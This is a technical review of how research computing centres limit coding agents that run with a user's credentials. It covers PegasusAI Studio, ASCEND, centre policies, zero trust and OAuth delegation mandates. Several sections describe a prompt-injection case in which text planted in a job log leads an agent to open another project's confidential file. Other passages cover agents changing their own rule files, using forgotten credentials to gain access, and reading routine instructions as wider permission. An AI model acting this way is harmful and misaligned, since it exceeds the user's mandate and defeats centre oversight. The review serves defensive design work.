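Few centres create a separate project for each piece of work, so an agent commonly has all the access of the person who started it. PegasusAI Studio deliberately works this way and adds controls. Studio, described in *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, November 2026), is a website where researchers build, run and repair scientific workflows with the help of a coding agent. A workflow is a set of jobs, some of which need the results of others. The Pegasus program plans the jobs and their data transfers, and HTCondor, the scheduler that also supplies SciTokens, runs them.

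### How the agent gets its user's identity

A session on Studio's public website begins as follows:

1. The researcher logs in with a university account through CILogon, a federated login service.
2. An identity broker passes the result to JupyterHub, a program that gives each user a separate working environment.
3. JupyterHub creates a fresh HTCondor token for the researcher and starts a container with the researcher's home directory attached.
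4. The agent runs inside the container. Like every other program there, it has the researcher's Unix identity and can use the token.
5. When the agent submits a workflow, HTCondor records the jobs as the researcher's.

Studio gives an agent no privilege that its user lacks, and it has no shared service account for running agents. Such an account would need access to every user's files, so planted text that hijacked one agent could expose the data of people who had never used an agent. Studio also works with unmodified versions of Pegasus and HTCondor, so a centre can apply its existing permissions, quotas and job records to an agent's work.

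The same rule covers computers that users bring. A researcher with an allocation on another cluster can lease nodes there and attach them to Studio, and only that researcher's jobs can run on them. The team tested this on Expanse, a supercomputer in San Diego, with a workflow that reconstructs images of a black hole. All 31 of its computing steps ran on the user's leased nodes. An agent that submits too much work this way uses up only its own user's allocation.

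Thareja and colleagues say that the design attributes every agent action to a user. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue almost the opposite in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, written for Aurite AI, a company developing controls for agents. They say that giving an agent a person's credentials destroys attribution, because no one can later distinguish the agent's actions from the person's in the logs. Both are right, because Studio's job records show whose account is responsible but not whether the researcher or the agent chose a particular command.

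Administrators can answer the second question only for some users. Studio always keeps general measurements, such as how long the agent's tools ran, but it keeps the text of conversations and the commands the agent ran only if the user has agreed. This is a reasonable protection for unpublished research, though after an incident administrators may know that an agent was active without knowing what it did.

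### When Studio asks the user

Studio limits what the agent can do with its user's access without approval. By default, the agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. It must ask before it writes anywhere else in the home directory, because a change to its own settings could remove its restrictions. It must also ask before every workflow submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Read-only actions, such as reading logs, need no approval.

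The black hole workflow shows that an agent can make useful repairs while still asking the user for approval. The workflow's first two runs on the website failed because three of the four containers it needed were missing. The agent read the logs, identified the problem and, with the user's approval, rebuilt the containers and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two prompts.

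The evidence is much weaker on security. The team chose its own case studies, and most users so far have been Studio's developers or collaborators who already knew Pegasus. They are better able than a new doctoral student to notice a strange request. The website also scans text sent to the language model for signs of prompt injection, but Thareja and colleagues report no tests of how much the scanner catches or how the whole system performs under attack.

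The approval rules also leave two gaps. An agent can read material unrelated to its task without asking for approval. An agent repairing one workflow could also change another without asking, because the free-editing rule covers the user's workflow directories in general.

### ASCEND: the same account from a laptop

Researchers can let an agent use their account without help from a computing centre. Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026), in *ASCEND*, describe a system that runs the agent on the researcher's laptop. The researcher logs in to the cluster once, with a password and a second factor, and the agent's tools can then reuse the open connection for eight hours. In one recorded case, the agent rewrote a published geophysics program to run in parallel, which cut its running time from about 12 hours to two.

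Liu and colleagues emphasise that the language model, which runs on a company's servers, holds no credentials. This protects the researcher's password and keys from the company, but it does little to limit a hijacked agent. The agent program on the laptop runs the commands the model proposes with the researcher's access, so the model can cause the same harm as if it held the keys.

ASCEND includes a program that checks job requests against a cluster's rules. In a test with 30 deliberate violations, it rejected 29 and held the other for approval because the job would have used too many GPU-hours. It also refused three of 14 legitimate requests, which would give users a reason to avoid it. The check is optional, so the agent can send jobs straight to the scheduler, as it did in all four recorded research cases. The researcher also owns the files that contain the rules, so an agent running as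 the researcher may be able to change them.

The approval prompts in Studio are therefore a firmer control than ASCEND's checker, although neither system gives the agent a narrower account than its user's. Liu and colleagues propose an "action contract" that would come closer to limiting the agent to its task. It would specify the permitted operation, project directory, machine, resources and budget, such as two retries and eight GPU-hours. The current program checks some of these fields for each request but does not yet add up an agent's usage across requests.

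### How computing centres have responded

Several centres have written rules for agents that use a user's credentials. Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC* covers Triton, a cluster at Aalto University in Finland, and LUMI's *AI agent guide* adapts that guidance for a much larger machine. Aalto has a separate login server for coding tools. Administrators may stop an agent without notice if it makes the server unstable, and the person who runs the agent remains responsible for whatever it does.

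Aalto also publishes sample rules for users to copy into their agents' instructions. These tell the agent to ask before it submits jobs or deletes files, and to wait at least 15 seconds between checks of the queue. The rules should prevent many accidents, but like the skills that Isambard's operators wrote, they are only text that the agent reads, so a hijacked agent may ignore them.

Aalto's advice on containers offers more protection. Choosing a project directory in an agent's settings may not keep the agent out of the researcher's other files, but a container that holds only the project's directories does, because the other files are not in it. The researcher has to set up the container, but their account does not need to change.

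Other centres focus on the login nodes, which all users share. Harvard's research computing group, FASRC, asks users to limit the number of agents they run there. CHTC, the high-throughput computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lets agents prepare jobs and investigate failures, but not run the scientific work itself, on its submission servers. Purdue RCAC's *acceptable use* policy requires agents to run any substantial computation through Slurm with a time limit, so that a forgotten job eventually stops. These rules protect other users from overload, but they would not stop a hijacked agent from copying a confidential file.

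The University of Southern California enforces some of its rules through software. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes settings that the centre installs for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The settings forbid some actions, such as reading the user's private SSH keys, and require the user's approval for others. Users cannot switch to a mode that skips these prompts. These settings are stronger than written advice, but they cover only the agents that the centre configures.

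The strictest centres want a person to make each decision. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, says that AI tools should write workflow files instead of submitting or managing jobs directly. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* page forbids agents from submitting jobs or running system commands without the user's explicit approval. It also bans unattended agents and agents that start other agents.

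The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* defines an autonomous workflow as one in which an agent acts repeatedly, without approval for each action, until it reaches a goal. On a plain reading, this covers an agent that edits a program, tests it and tries again until it works. Studio by default lets the agent edit workflow files without asking, which would probably be too permissive for Arizona.

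These rules, like BriCS's advice to review every command, involve a person who knows the purpose of the work, but they make agents much less convenient. People who see dozens of similar prompts may also stop reading them.

### The hijacked authorised agent

Li (2026) introduced the term hijacked authorised agent in July, in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*. Li assumes that the user started the agent for a legitimate task and that its access is set up correctly. The attacker can only influence something the agent reads, such as a file, a job log, a tool description or a message from another agent. The attacker has not stolen a password, gained administrator access or altered the language model.

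Li also describes how supercomputers differ from the email and banking systems in which researchers have mostly tested prompt injection. A planted instruction can remain in shared storage for weeks until an agent reads it. An agent that repairs jobs cannot ignore their logs, because they contain the evidence it needs. The same agent can often submit jobs, so a mistake may use up a large allocation. Many researchers also use one account for several projects.

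Suppose a researcher belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The agent reads the job's log, follows an instruction that somebody planted there, and opens a confidential file in project B. The operating system allows this because the researcher belongs to project B, and it records an ordinary read by the researcher. If the agent includes the file in its next request to the language model, a network monitor may detect only encrypted traffic to an approved service.

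A container with only project A's files would stop this agent. So would Isambard's separate account for each project, if the agent worked inside a session for project A. Under Arizona's rules, the user would have to approve the command that opened the file and might wonder why the agent needed it. Approval rules like Studio's would probably not help, because they let the agent read files without asking.

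Li goes through the usual controls and asks what each can establish about such an agent:

| Control | What it verifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login and zero-trust identity checks | The user's identity and attributes | Whether the user's request or planted text led to the action |
| File permissions and zones | Which resources the account may use | Whether the current task needs them |
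| Scheduler records and quotas | How much the account has used | Whether the user wanted that use |
| Separation between users | That users cannot interfere with one another | A change of direction within one user's session |
| Monitoring of files and networks | Movement of data through the channels it watches | Disclosure through an approved channel |
| Log of the agent's actions | What the agent did | Whether the action served the task |

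Studio depends on most of these controls, so the table is a fair guide to its limits. But Li leaves out human approval, the part of Studio best able to connect an action with the user's purpose. Li also considers zero trust only as a check on identity and attributes, although its designers allowed for more.

Li's position paper gives good reasons to expect that a hijacked agent could pass the usual checks, but it has no data on how often a planted instruction would succeed against a current model. An agent can also exceed its task without any attacker. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving them wider permission.

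Li plans to measure the problem with a benchmark called TaskBound. Each test will combine a task with a written policy on what the agent may do and a fixed procedure for detecting violations. The tests will cover Slurm jobs, files belonging to particular projects and unnoticed changes to scientific settings. Like AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark with 97 office, banking and travel tasks, TaskBound will score both useful work and resistance to attack. Scoring both matters because an agent that refused to read logs would be safe from text planted in them but could not repair a job.

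### Why equal requests get equal decisions

The example of projects A and B illustrates a more general limit. An access policy can be written as a function:

*decision = P(subject, resource, action, context)*

The subject is the account making the request. The resource is what the account would use, and the action is what it would do with that resource. The context is everything else the policy uses, such as the time, the device and the account's recent behaviour.

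The policy is a function of subject, resource, action and context, so if two requests match on all four, it must allow both or refuse both. The reason for a request is not an input, so it cannot change the decision.

Suppose the researcher has a good reason to open the file on another day. A similar job works in project B, and the researcher asks the agent to compare the two projects' settings. The two requests can then look like this:

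| Input | The researcher wants a comparison | Planted text redirects the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The researcher's account | The researcher's account |
| Resource | A settings file in project B | The same file |
| Action | Read | Read |
| Context | Usual laptop, working hours | Usual laptop, working hours |
| **Decision from these four inputs** | **Allow** | **Allow** |
| Task | Compare the settings of A and B | Find out why the job in A failed |
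| **Possible decision with the task added** | **Allow** | **Refuse** |

Stricter rules cannot distinguish the two requests while the four inputs stay the same. A centre could forbid the researcher's agents from opening project B at all, but that would also prevent the comparison. Adding the task as a fifth input solves this particular problem, because the policy can then allow access to project B's files only when the task mentions them.

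Checking the agent's task does less to prevent harm inside project A. To repair the job, the agent needs permission to edit its settings. It might correct a mistyped file name, or planted text might lead it to change a physical constant in the simulation. If the policy describes both actions as "edit the settings file", all five inputs to the access decision are the same, so both edits get the same decision.

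A more detailed policy could allow the agent to change file names and memory limits but not physical constants. That would stop this attack, but it would also stop the agent from repairing a failure caused by a wrong constant. The centre would have to know a good deal about each project's science to write such rules.

Even the most detailed description of an action may not show whether it is helpful or harmful, because the same command can be either, depending on the user's intent, and the task description may not state that intent. The student's agent that deleted earlier results to free space is an example.

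This kind of harm can be hard to notice afterwards. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, points out that changing one parameter can alter a result but not the form of the output. A policy may correctly allow a job that computes the wrong thing.

Li suggests another possible input, a record of where each piece of the agent's information came from. If only the log mentioned project B, a policy could flag the request as suspicious. This could work well in the example, but less well for edits inside project A. There, the agent relies on the log to learn what went wrong, so the label "came from the log" would apply to both a correct repair and sabotage.

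The argument holds only if the inputs are exactly equal, and in practice the context may differ. A hijacked agent might read more files than usual or open them in an odd order, and a policy that considers recent behaviour could respond to that. AEGIS, a proposed monitor, goes further by comparing a running agent's behaviour with its task. But an agent legitimately comparing two projects may also look unusual.

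### Does zero trust fail by construction?

Fatmi (2026) goes further in *Faramesh*, arguing that identity-based controls, including role-based access control and zero trust, cannot "by construction" govern what an agent does, however well a centre sets them up. In this account, such controls base decisions on the user, the resource and the user's role or permissions, but never on the particular action, so an agent with valid credentials can do anything those credentials allow.

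Faramesh is Fatmi's alternative, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as deploying a program.
2. Faramesh converts the proposal into a standard form, so that two differently worded requests for the same operation look the same.
3. It compares this form with the current policy and the state of the system.
4. It permits the action, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide. If the check itself fails, the action does not go ahead.
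5. The tool carries out the action only if it receives a signed approval for that exact action.

Fatmi tested a prototype on one computer, where a typical decision took about two milliseconds. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly, without an approval, failed. This is good evidence that the checkpoint can be fast and that a cooperating tool can reject unapproved actions, but the test did not compare the prototype with a working zero-trust system.

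Zero trust, as Rose and colleagues describe it, can check more than credentials. The decision point can consider the request itself and the requester's behaviour, and can check again during a session. Fatmi's function of user, resource and permission leaves most of this out. Oak Ridge's S3M is a practical example of a system that starts with the user's identity but still checks each job request against the project's allocation and the machine's rules.

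On this view, the structure of zero trust does not prevent it from controlling agents. The usual inputs to an access decision omit the agent's task, but an organisation could add it. If the decision point received the information that the agent was repairing a job in project A, it could refuse the read in project B, and the system would still be zero trust.

Fatmi anticipates part of this reply, arguing that anyone who adds a standard form for actions and a compulsory check before each one has rebuilt Faramesh. But if every successful extension of zero trust counts as Faramesh, the claim that zero trust fails is true only by definition. Fatmi also accepts that organisations still need identity-based controls for authentication and broad limits on access.

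Fatmi's criticism is more convincing as a description of how many centres use these controls. Isambard's login nodes, for instance, ordinarily check a certificate only when a session opens. Whatever the system is called, checking each action would improve access control for agents.

Faramesh would not remove the limit on equal requests, though. It must return the same decision whenever the action, policy and system state are the same, and Fatmi presents this consistency as one of its main strengths. It also discards the prompt and the agent's explanation when it converts a proposal into its standard form, so the researcher's comparison and the hijacked agent's read would reach the policy as the same action. Because Fatmi explicitly leaves intent out of the design, somebody must still supply the task, as with zero trust.

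Faramesh would also be harder to install on a supercomputer than in Fatmi's test. Its guarantee depends on every tool rejecting actions that lack an approval. An agent with a shell can use hundreds of ordinary programs that read and write files directly, none of which check for a signed approval. The centre would have to build the check into the filesystem and the scheduler, or remove the agent's shell access.

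Adding the task as an input raises a practical problem for either design. If the agent describes its own task after reading the log, planted text can lead it to report that it needs project B. The user therefore has to set the task before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a component that the agent cannot change has to attach the task to every request. Li leaves open whether that component should belong to the agent's software, the scheduler, the filesystem or a separate monitor. Li also asks how users can specify a task when their research is exploratory and they do not yet know which files they will need.

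## OAuth delegation: giving an agent an identity and a mandate of its own

A signed access token can attach the user's task limits to every request in a form the agent cannot change. Several proposals would extend OAuth, the standard SciTokens is based on, so that a token names the user and the agent separately and gives the agent a mandate that covers only part of the user's access.

South (2025) argued for this approach in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. South found that existing OAuth tools work well when one organisation runs the services and the user is present, but less well when an agent crosses into another organisation, runs for days without its user, or works for several people at once. Agents in research computing may do any of these.

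### Two names in one token

An agent impersonates its user when a service cannot distinguish the agent's requests from the user's. This can happen on Isambard, where the certificate identifies only the researcher, and in PegasusAI Studio, where job records do not show who chose a command. South wants to replace impersonation with delegation, in which the token identifies both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it.

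The technical basis is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues from January 2020. It describes how a program can present one token to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and receive a different one. If the new token identifies only the user, in its `sub` (subject) field, whoever presents it appears to be the user. A delegation token also identifies the agent, in an `act` (actor) field.

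A centre could use the second name to apply separate rules to agents, such as letting researchers open confidential files but refusing their agents. The name would also improve the logs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft standard (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), requires the record of each access decision to include the agent, the user, the resource and the requested action. On a supercomputer, this record could end when a job starts, because the scheduler and filesystem normally work with Unix accounts. The gateway that accepted the job would have to store the job number with the agent's name.

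Developers have not settled where the agent's name should go. South suggests the `act` or `azp` field, while Kasselman and colleagues use `client_id`. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications do not represent the actor consistently across token types. In a federation like EuroHPC's, a centre that looked in the wrong field could mistake an agent's request for the user's own.

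Agents that serve a whole team raise a further problem, because OAuth is designed for a single user. South gives the example of a finance director's agent that answers questions in a shared chat channel and reveals salaries that only the director may see. A research group's agent could leak a confidential dataset in the same way, even if its token correctly named both the agent and the group's leader. South found no widely used protocol that limits such an agent to what everyone in the channel may see.

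### How the agent would get its mandate

Take the researcher who belongs to projects A and B and wants an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. Under the approach that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the agent would get its access as follows:

1. The system that starts the agent checks the program and gives it a short-lived credential of its own.
2. The agent sends the researcher's browser to the authorisation server with a request for the access it needs.
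3. The researcher logs in, reads the request and approves it.
4. The server sends a one-time code back to the agent through the browser.
5. The agent presents the code and uses its own credential to prove which agent it is.
6. The server issues an access token that names the researcher and the agent and lists the approved access.
7. The agent presents this token with each request, and the service checks it before acting.

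*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed adding the agent's name to the approval request so that the researcher would know which program was making it.

The researcher's password never reaches the agent. Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model itself access to any credentials, so that planted text cannot make the model reveal them. Instead, the program that runs the model holds the token. As with ASCEND, this protects credentials more against theft than against misuse.

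The mandate also does little to restrict an agent that can find a broader credential. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more. For example, an agent on the researcher's laptop might have a token for one directory in project A, while an SSH key in another folder gives access to both projects. NIST suggests running local agents in a tightly controlled container, which could prevent the agent from reaching the key.

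### What a workload identity proves

The agent's own credential is a workload identity, which identifies a running program instead of a person. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an established way to provide one. It gives the program an identifier such as `spiffe://hpc.example/agents/debugger` and a short-lived credential that proves the program's right to use it. Here `hpc.example` is the trust domain, the set of systems under one authority.

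Before issuing the credential, the system can check evidence about the program and its environment. According to Kasselman and colleagues, this may include measurements of the software's integrity, the machine it runs on, its configuration and evidence from secure hardware. The system can repeat the check at each renewal and refuse a new credential if something has changed.

A valid credential is therefore good evidence that the program passed the centre's checks at the last renewal. This helps keep out impostors, but a hijacked agent would normally pass too, because text planted in a job log can hijack it without changing the code, the machine or the configuration. South notes that a workload identity confirms what a program is, but that an agent's behaviour also matters, and recommends adding details such as the model and its version. These details would help a centre bar a model with a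 known weakness, but they would not show whether an agent had since read a planted instruction.

SPIFFE also depends on control of the infrastructure. A centre could check an agent on its own nodes, but it lacks that control over a researcher's laptop, where BriCS tells Isambard users to run their agents. For agents hosted by a company, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, proposes that the hosting platform vouch for each one. The platform would give every agent an identifier that it never reassigns, and an outside service would establish trust in the platform once. This resembles federated login, with the company in place of the university, and the centre would likewise depend on how carefully the company did its checks.

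Some current systems provide much weaker identities. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular way to connect agents to tools, has let any program register for an identifier. South warns that such an identifier may have no link to a real developer or organisation. The centre's staff would see the identifier in their logs but would not know whom to contact about the agent.

### A token for the project A task

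Ordinary OAuth scopes are short labels, which are awkward for expressing exact limits. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a standard also known as RFC 9396, introduced a structured field called `authorization_details`. One example in the standard authorises a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. The researcher's mandate for project A could use the same structure:

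```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.hpc.example",
  "sub": "researcher-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://hpc.example/agents/debugger" },
  "aud": "https://gateway.hpc.example",
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796641200,
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "hpc_task",
      "actions": ["read", "write", "submit_job"],
      "directory": "/projects/A/run-112",
      "max_jobs": 2,
      "max_gpu_hours": 64,
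      "purpose": "Find out why the job in run-112 failed"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `iat` and `exp` fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds, here 7,200 seconds (two hours) apart. The `type` field determines what the rest of the entry may contain. `hpc_task` is a made-up type, and real centres would have to agree on its fields and their meanings before using it. Zehavi (2026) notes that the 2023 standard provides no way to publish a description of a type, so developers have to rely on separate agreements. Zehavi's draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would let programs look up these descriptions, which could help centres in a federation describe permissions in the same way.

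A centre could enforce most of the fields with existing technology, but several would need new connections between components:

| Field | Can a centre enforce it today? | Component responsible |
|---|---|---|
| `sub`: the user | Yes, by matching the user to a local account | Gateway |
| `act`: the agent | Partly; the gateway can apply rules to agents, but jobs and files belong to a Unix account | Gateway |
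| `aud`: where the token is valid | Yes | Gateway |
| `exp`: two hours | Yes for new requests; each job also needs an end time | Gateway and scheduler |
| `directory` | Yes, with a restricted container or storage that checks tokens; ordinary file permissions ignore the token | Filesystem or container software |
| `max_jobs`: two | Partly; a scheduler can limit jobs running or waiting at once, but a lifetime total needs a counter | Gateway |
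| `max_gpu_hours`: 64 | Yes, if the centre sets up a temporary budget for this mandate | Scheduler |
| `purpose` | No; the centre can only record it | None |

The gateway is the natural place to combine these controls. South describes how a gateway can exchange a detailed agent token for the older kind of credential that a service behind it expects. At a supercomputing centre, the gateway could also turn the mandate into scheduler settings and start the job in a container that holds only the permitted directory. Oak Ridge's S3M would be a good starting point because it already checks each job request against the project's allocation.

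A job's actual GPU-hour use is unknown until it ends, so the gateway could enforce the mandate's limit by reserving the full requested amount at submission. A job requesting 32 GPUs for an hour would reserve half of the mandate's 64 GPU-hours. If it failed after six minutes, having used 3.2 GPU-hours, the gateway could return the other 28.8. Without reservations, the agent could submit two large jobs that each fit within the limit but together exceed it.

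Existing agent platforms are further ahead on identity than on budgets. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a company's open-source platform that gives every running agent its own certificate and keeps secrets out of the container that runs the model, but it lists firm spending caps as a future feature. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) treats budgets as an operational matter for each service. This is reasonable for a general standard, but computing time is one of the main things a supercomputing centre has to control.

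### Passing part of the mandate to a second agent

Suppose the debugging agent suspects a faulty setting and asks a second agent to test a correction. The second agent needs only a test directory, one short job and half an hour. South uses the term scope attenuation for narrowing permissions at each handover. With token exchange, the debugging agent would present its token to the authorisation server and request a smaller one for the test agent. The server would check that every requested permission fell within the original mandate before issuing it:

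| Limit | Original mandate | Test agent receives | Debugging agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory | `/projects/A/run-112` | `/projects/A/run-112/test` | `/projects/A/run-112` |
| Jobs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPU-hours | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| Time | 2 hours | 30 minutes | Whatever remains of the 2 hours |

The server has to subtract the jobs and GPU-hours it grants in each new token from the original token's remaining allowance. If it only checked that each new token allowed less than the original, the debugging agent could request tokens for ten agents. Together they could run ten jobs and use 160 GPU-hours, even if each stayed within its own limits.

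Handing over the whole token would be simpler but much riskier. The test agent could use both jobs and all 64 GPU-hours, and overwrite the original results. Its actions would appear in the logs as the debugging agent's, and the centre could not stop one agent without stopping the other. Kasselman and colleagues warn against a similar practice, in which a tool forwards an agent's token to another service, because it makes theft and wider attacks easier.

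A centre can make a copied token useless by tying it to a secret key that only the debugging agent holds. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) for this. The test agent would then have to request its own token or ask the debugging agent to send requests on its behalf. If the debugging agent forwarded every request it received, the key would not prevent misuse.

The new token would still name the researcher as the subject and the test agent as the current actor, and it could list the debugging agent as an earlier actor. However, according to a draft on chains of actors from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, the 2020 standard treats earlier actors as informational only and does not define how to preserve and check the whole chain. A service can therefore check that the issuer signed the latest token, but it may not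 be able to verify every handover that led to it.

Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, allow an agent to add restrictions to a token without contacting the authorisation server. This is quicker and works during a server outage. It suits restrictions on directories and expiry times better than shared budgets, because several agents can safely use the same directory but cannot each spend the same GPU-hours. South notes that these tokens are harder to revoke.

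The problem grows when the second agent belongs to another organisation. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing mechanisms do not adequately limit or verify authority that passes through several agents across organisations. A workflow that spans EuroHPC centres would face this problem even if every centre accepted the same login.

### Fewer requests for approval

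A mandate can spare the researcher dozens of separate decisions. South describes an advertising agent that receives one instruction and makes hundreds of changes within seconds. A person asked to approve each change would soon approve changes without reading them, a problem known as consent fatigue. NIST compares this to attacks in which someone with a stolen password floods a user's phone with login prompts until the user accepts one.

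In the project A example, one approval could cover all the reading and editing in the job's directory and up to two new jobs. If the agent needed anything else, the authorisation server could send a request to the researcher's phone using the Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) protocol. The agent could continue with other work while it waited. When the researcher wanted to compare the two projects, they could approve a single read of project B's settings file this way.

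The same request might also expose a hijacked agent, since a researcher who had asked only about project A would have reason to question the request. But CIBA lets the agent attach a message explaining what it wants, and text planted by an attacker could lead the agent to give a plausible excuse. The phone should therefore show the exact file and action as well as the agent's explanation.

Kasselman and colleagues require the authorisation server to make the final decision, because an agent could falsely report that its user agreed. They therefore do not accept a click in the agent's own window as sufficient authorisation. They acknowledge that CIBA does not fit every case, because the request has to come from the agent's side, while a service may need the user's confirmation partway through an operation.

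### Taking the mandate back

South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem for chains of agents. A service that checks a token's signature without contacting the issuer may keep accepting the token after the issuer has cancelled it. The gateway could avoid this by checking with the authorisation server before each action that the token is still valid, but then agents could not work when that server was down.

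Alternatively, the server could notify the services that rely on it. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework provides standard messages for events such as a revoked session, a disabled account or a suspected stolen token. Kasselman and colleagues require services that receive such a message to stop using the old authorisation without undue delay. These messages could also help computing centres when a doctoral student's university login stops working because, unlike a failed login, they can include the reason.

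Cancelling a token would not stop a job that had already started. The gateway would have to find every job submitted under the mandate, including jobs from any second agent, and tell the scheduler to cancel them. The centre may also need to remove the agent's own identity, since a registered agent could request another token.

Because revocation may come too late, South recommends limiting the number of operations as well as the time. An agent can do a great deal in two hours, but the limit of two jobs applies even if nobody notices a problem, so a low limit on operations is a more dependable safeguard than a plan to react quickly.

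### Standards and drafts in late 2026

The two basic standards are finished, but most of the work specific to agents consists of Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless they are updated or replaced. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has progressed furthest of those discussed here, because an IETF working group has adopted it. Others range from narrow additions to broad combinations of existing tools. For example, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation through several agents, while *Agent Operation Authorization* (IETF, 2026) would record the user's original intent in the token.

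| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, token exchange | January 2020 | Proposed Standard |
| Lodderstedt and colleagues, detailed permissions | May 2023 | Proposed Standard |
| Dissanayaka and Senarath, naming the agent at approval | August 2025 | Expired on 26 February 2026 |
| IETF draft on agent operations | March 2026 | Draft with an expiry date of 17 September 2026 |
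| McGuinness, recording the actor | April 2026 | Draft with an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
| Zehavi, describing permission types | June 2026 | Draft |
| Kasselman and colleagues, general framework | 6 July 2026 | Adopted by a working group and replaced by its own draft |
| Xue, combined framework | 6 July 2026 | Draft |
| Carleton, agents on hosted platforms | August 2026 | Draft |
| Reece, delegation between organisations | August 2026 | Draft |
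| Kumar, OAuth profile for agents | 30 August 2026 | Draft |

"Proposed Standard" is the IETF's name for an approved specification that developers can use. A centre could reasonably build on token exchange and detailed permissions now, but should expect to change anything it builds on the newer drafts.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. On 5 February, it released a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and invited comments until 2 April. NIST (2026) asked how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to prevent or limit prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offered a summary of the comments and a collection of resources,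 but NIST had not yet published a draft description of the project.

### Limited damage and a stated purpose

Delegation can be worthwhile even if it does not prevent every hijacking. South argues that a strict limit on the number of operations keeps the possible damage predictable even if revocation is late, and that naming the agent separately lets people trace each action to its origin. If the centre can also revoke access quickly, it can stop the agent before it reaches the limit.

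In the project A example, a mandate for one directory in project A would stop a hijacked agent from opening the confidential file in project B. If the planted instruction told the agent to waste computing time instead, the agent could use at most 64 GPU-hours, about 0.13% of a 50,000 GPU-hour allocation like that of the doctoral student's climate project.

These benefits depend on the centre enforcing every limit and giving the agent no other means of access. Even then, the agent could damage the files in its permitted directory. It could also send their contents to an outside address, because the sample token does not restrict network connections. A centre would have to add that restriction separately.

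The mandate must also contain the right limits. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task a "mission", which is often written in ordinary language. They expect someone or something to translate it into permissions before the agent requests access, but their draft doesn't specify how. If the translation adds project B by mistake and the researcher approves it, the authorisation server will issue a valid token for both projects.

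The `purpose` field cannot correct such a mistake. The issuer's signature protects the text from later changes, so an investigator can compare the agent's actions with the recorded purpose. The field may also help the researcher notice a strange request before approving it. But the gateway cannot determine from this text whether an edit will help explain the failed job.

A payment is easier to authorise in this way because the amount, merchant and account largely define what the user has agreed to. A debugging task allows many different actions within the same limits. The purpose given in the token, "Find out why the job in run-112 failed", would be the same whether the agent corrected a mistyped file name or changed a physical constant in the simulation.

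## Deriving permissions from the description of a task

Somebody had to choose the limits in the sample mandate for project A, which allowed one directory, two jobs and 64 GPU-hours. Researchers do not usually include such limits in their instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "triage these tickets". The request states a goal but not the operations, files or recipients that an access control could check.

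The simplest solution is for a person to list the permissions for each task. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the researchers supplied the permitted actions and resources for each experimental task, and the model could not add to them. This works for a fixed set of tests, but a scientist who gives an agent ten jobs a day would probably start reusing old lists. Several groups have therefore tried to derive permissions from the text of the task.

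Such a system can make two kinds of error. Over-granting gives the agent a permission the task does not need, which a hijacked agent could misuse. Under-granting withholds a permission the task needs, so the agent fails or has to ask for more. Reducing one error often increases the other.

### A prediction made before the agent starts

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this idea on office work. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, had already proposed the design and released the test data. A new task goes through these steps:

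1. A classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories, reads the task description. For each of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, it estimates how likely the task is to need it.
2. The system keeps each permission whose estimate passes a cutoff. In the recommended version, the cutoff is 0.8 for the riskiest permissions and 0.4 for the safest.
3. It removes anything above the role ceiling, the most that the user's department may have for any task.
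4. Fixed rules break up dangerous pairs. For example, most departments' agents may not both read a database and make web requests.
5. The agent receives credentials for the permissions that remain and starts work.

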